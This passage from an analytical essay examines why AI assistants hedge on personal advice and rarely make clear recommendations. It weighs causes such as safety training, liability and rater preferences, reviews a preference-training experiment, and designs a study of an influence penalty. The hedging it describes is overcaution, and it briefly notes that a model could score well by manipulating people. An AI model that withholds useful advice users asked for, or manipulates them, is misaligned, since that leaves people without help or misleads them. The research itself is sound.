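Van Nuenen considers safety training the most plausible cause of the models' reluctance but acknowledges that the study can't separate it from other causes. Besides caution about influence, safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests and respond carefully to people in distress, and either lesson could make relationship advice gentler. No developer appears to have reported training a deployed assistant with a penalty for changing users' preferences.

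Instructions hidden in a product can't explain the Reddit results, because van Nuenen gave the models none. But when van Nuenen asked the models to reply to 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%. DeepSeek became very blunt, while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. Together with the quiz experiment, in which models told to persuade hedged less than people did, this suggests that much of the hedging is a default that a prompt can change, at least in some models.

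The models may also have learned an average of many kinds of advice. Their training data probably includes advice from counsellors, self-help books and other forums as well as blunt Reddit comments, and this mixture would recommend leaving less often than the top Reddit reply. Van Nuenen argues that averaging fits poorly with a gap that widens as human agreement grows. But averaging could easily produce a leave ratio that stays at about half the human level, so the results don't rule it out.

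Liability may also explain the hedging. The rule about regulated advice suggests that OpenAI takes it into account, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes maintaining the company's "license to operate" among the Model Spec's goals. If liability were the main cause, hedging should be heaviest on medical, legal and financial questions. In the Reddit comparison, the models used therapeutic language fairly evenly across topics. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, one model's reply talked about honouring personal boundaries, whereas the top human reply suggested dividing it by income. The even spread across topics looks more like a general style than a response to legal risk, although the study did not include medical or legal questions.

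A model may also avoid committing because its training penalised confident mistakes. This would explain why requests with little information received fewer direct answers. It doesn't explain why the longest of these requests received so few clarifying questions, since asking would have reduced the risk of error. A rule against influence doesn't explain the pattern well either. The schoolteacher's choice of career is just as personal in a short message as in a long one, so such a rule should affect both similarly.

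Raters' preferences during training could make models either more or less willing to commit. Raters may reward sympathy, which would help explain the models' constant validation. But Cheng and colleagues found that people shown two replies slightly preferred the one that decided for the user. Training on ratings like these should make models more willing to commit.

Finally, a model may misjudge what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues asked models to choose, before replying, whether the user wanted a fast answer, lasting understanding or help working the matter out alone. Three commercial models chose the fast answer 49–58% of the time, while four smaller open-weight models chose it no more than 8% of the time. Models were more likely to decide for the user when told that the user wanted a fast answer, and less likely when told that the user wanted to work things out alone. An assistant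 with no concern about influence could therefore seem evasive because it assumed that the schoolteacher wanted to think aloud.

### The nearest existing experiment

Cheng and colleagues came closer than the other studies to testing a cause directly, because they changed how models were trained. They took 6,821 prompts that had received oracular replies and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a less oracular alternative to each reply. They then trained four small open-weight models using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce one of two replies and less likely to produce the other. The retrained models decided for users less often and asked more clarifying questions.

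An automated scorer trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the retrained models lower, with the largest drops for the models that changed the most. In another test, 198 people compared pairs of replies from before and after the training. People who chose the reply they preferred picked the retrained model's reply 46% of the time. Those asked to imagine that they wanted to reason for themselves and reach their own interpretation picked it 53% of the time.

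Both results are close to an even split. The reported statistics appear to treat each person's ten choices as independent, which would overstate the evidence, and even so the 53% result was barely significant. The participants were also judging replies to other people's questions, so they had no decision to make and could not find out whether the advice worked.

The training discouraged verdicts, interpretations and ready-made messages whether or not they would have changed what anyone wanted, so it did not penalise influence as such. A vivid but neutral description of life on a hospital ward might change the teacher's mind without being oracular. A reply that made the decision for the teacher would be oracular even if it confirmed an existing plan and changed nothing. The preferred replies also came from a different model, so the retrained models may have picked up other features of its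 writing. The experiment shows that training can make a model less willing to decide for people, and that this can make its replies slightly less popular, but it does not show whether the advice became worse.

### An experiment that would isolate the cause

A cleaner test would train several copies of one model on the same conversations, with the same reward for helpful answers. The copies would differ only in λ, the weight of the penalty for influence, which might be zero, low, medium or high. The copy with λ = 0 is essential because further training can change a model's style even without a penalty. Another copy could have a penalty for confident mistakes instead of influence, to show whether avoiding errors produces the same kind of hedging.

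To calculate the penalty, the researchers would need to estimate how much each reply changes what people want. They could ask volunteers to rate their options before and after reading a reply, then train a second model to predict the change in ratings. They would also have to choose a baseline, such as the change in people who read a plain list of considerations.

People facing real decisions would then talk to a randomly chosen copy without knowing which one it was. Experts, who also wouldn't know which copy gave the advice, could judge whether it suited the person's circumstances. The researchers could follow participants for months to learn what they did and whether they would choose the same way again. Some of the questions should have checkable answers, such as which of two loans costs less, because satisfaction is a poor test of good advice. The study should also include situations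 where a model could score well by manipulating people, since the penalty is meant to prevent this.

The sample would have to be large. Suppose 60% of people advised by the unpenalised copy were later satisfied with their decision, compared with 55% of those advised by a penalised one. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 6,000 in total for four values of λ.

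Half of the participants in each group could use a version with an added instruction to make a clear recommendation. If the penalised copies then gave advice as good as the unpenalised one, the penalty would have changed only their default behaviour, and users could ask for a clear recommendation to recover most of what they had lost. If the advice was still worse, the penalty would have done damage that the instruction could not fully undo.

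Even a clear result would show only what a penalty can do to a model, not why existing assistants hedge. To find that out, a developer would have to retrain its assistant several times, each time leaving out one component, such as the examples that teach neutrality or the ratings that reward sympathy. Outside researchers can do this with models whose full training data and methods are public, but for most commercial assistants, only the companies have the data and methods.
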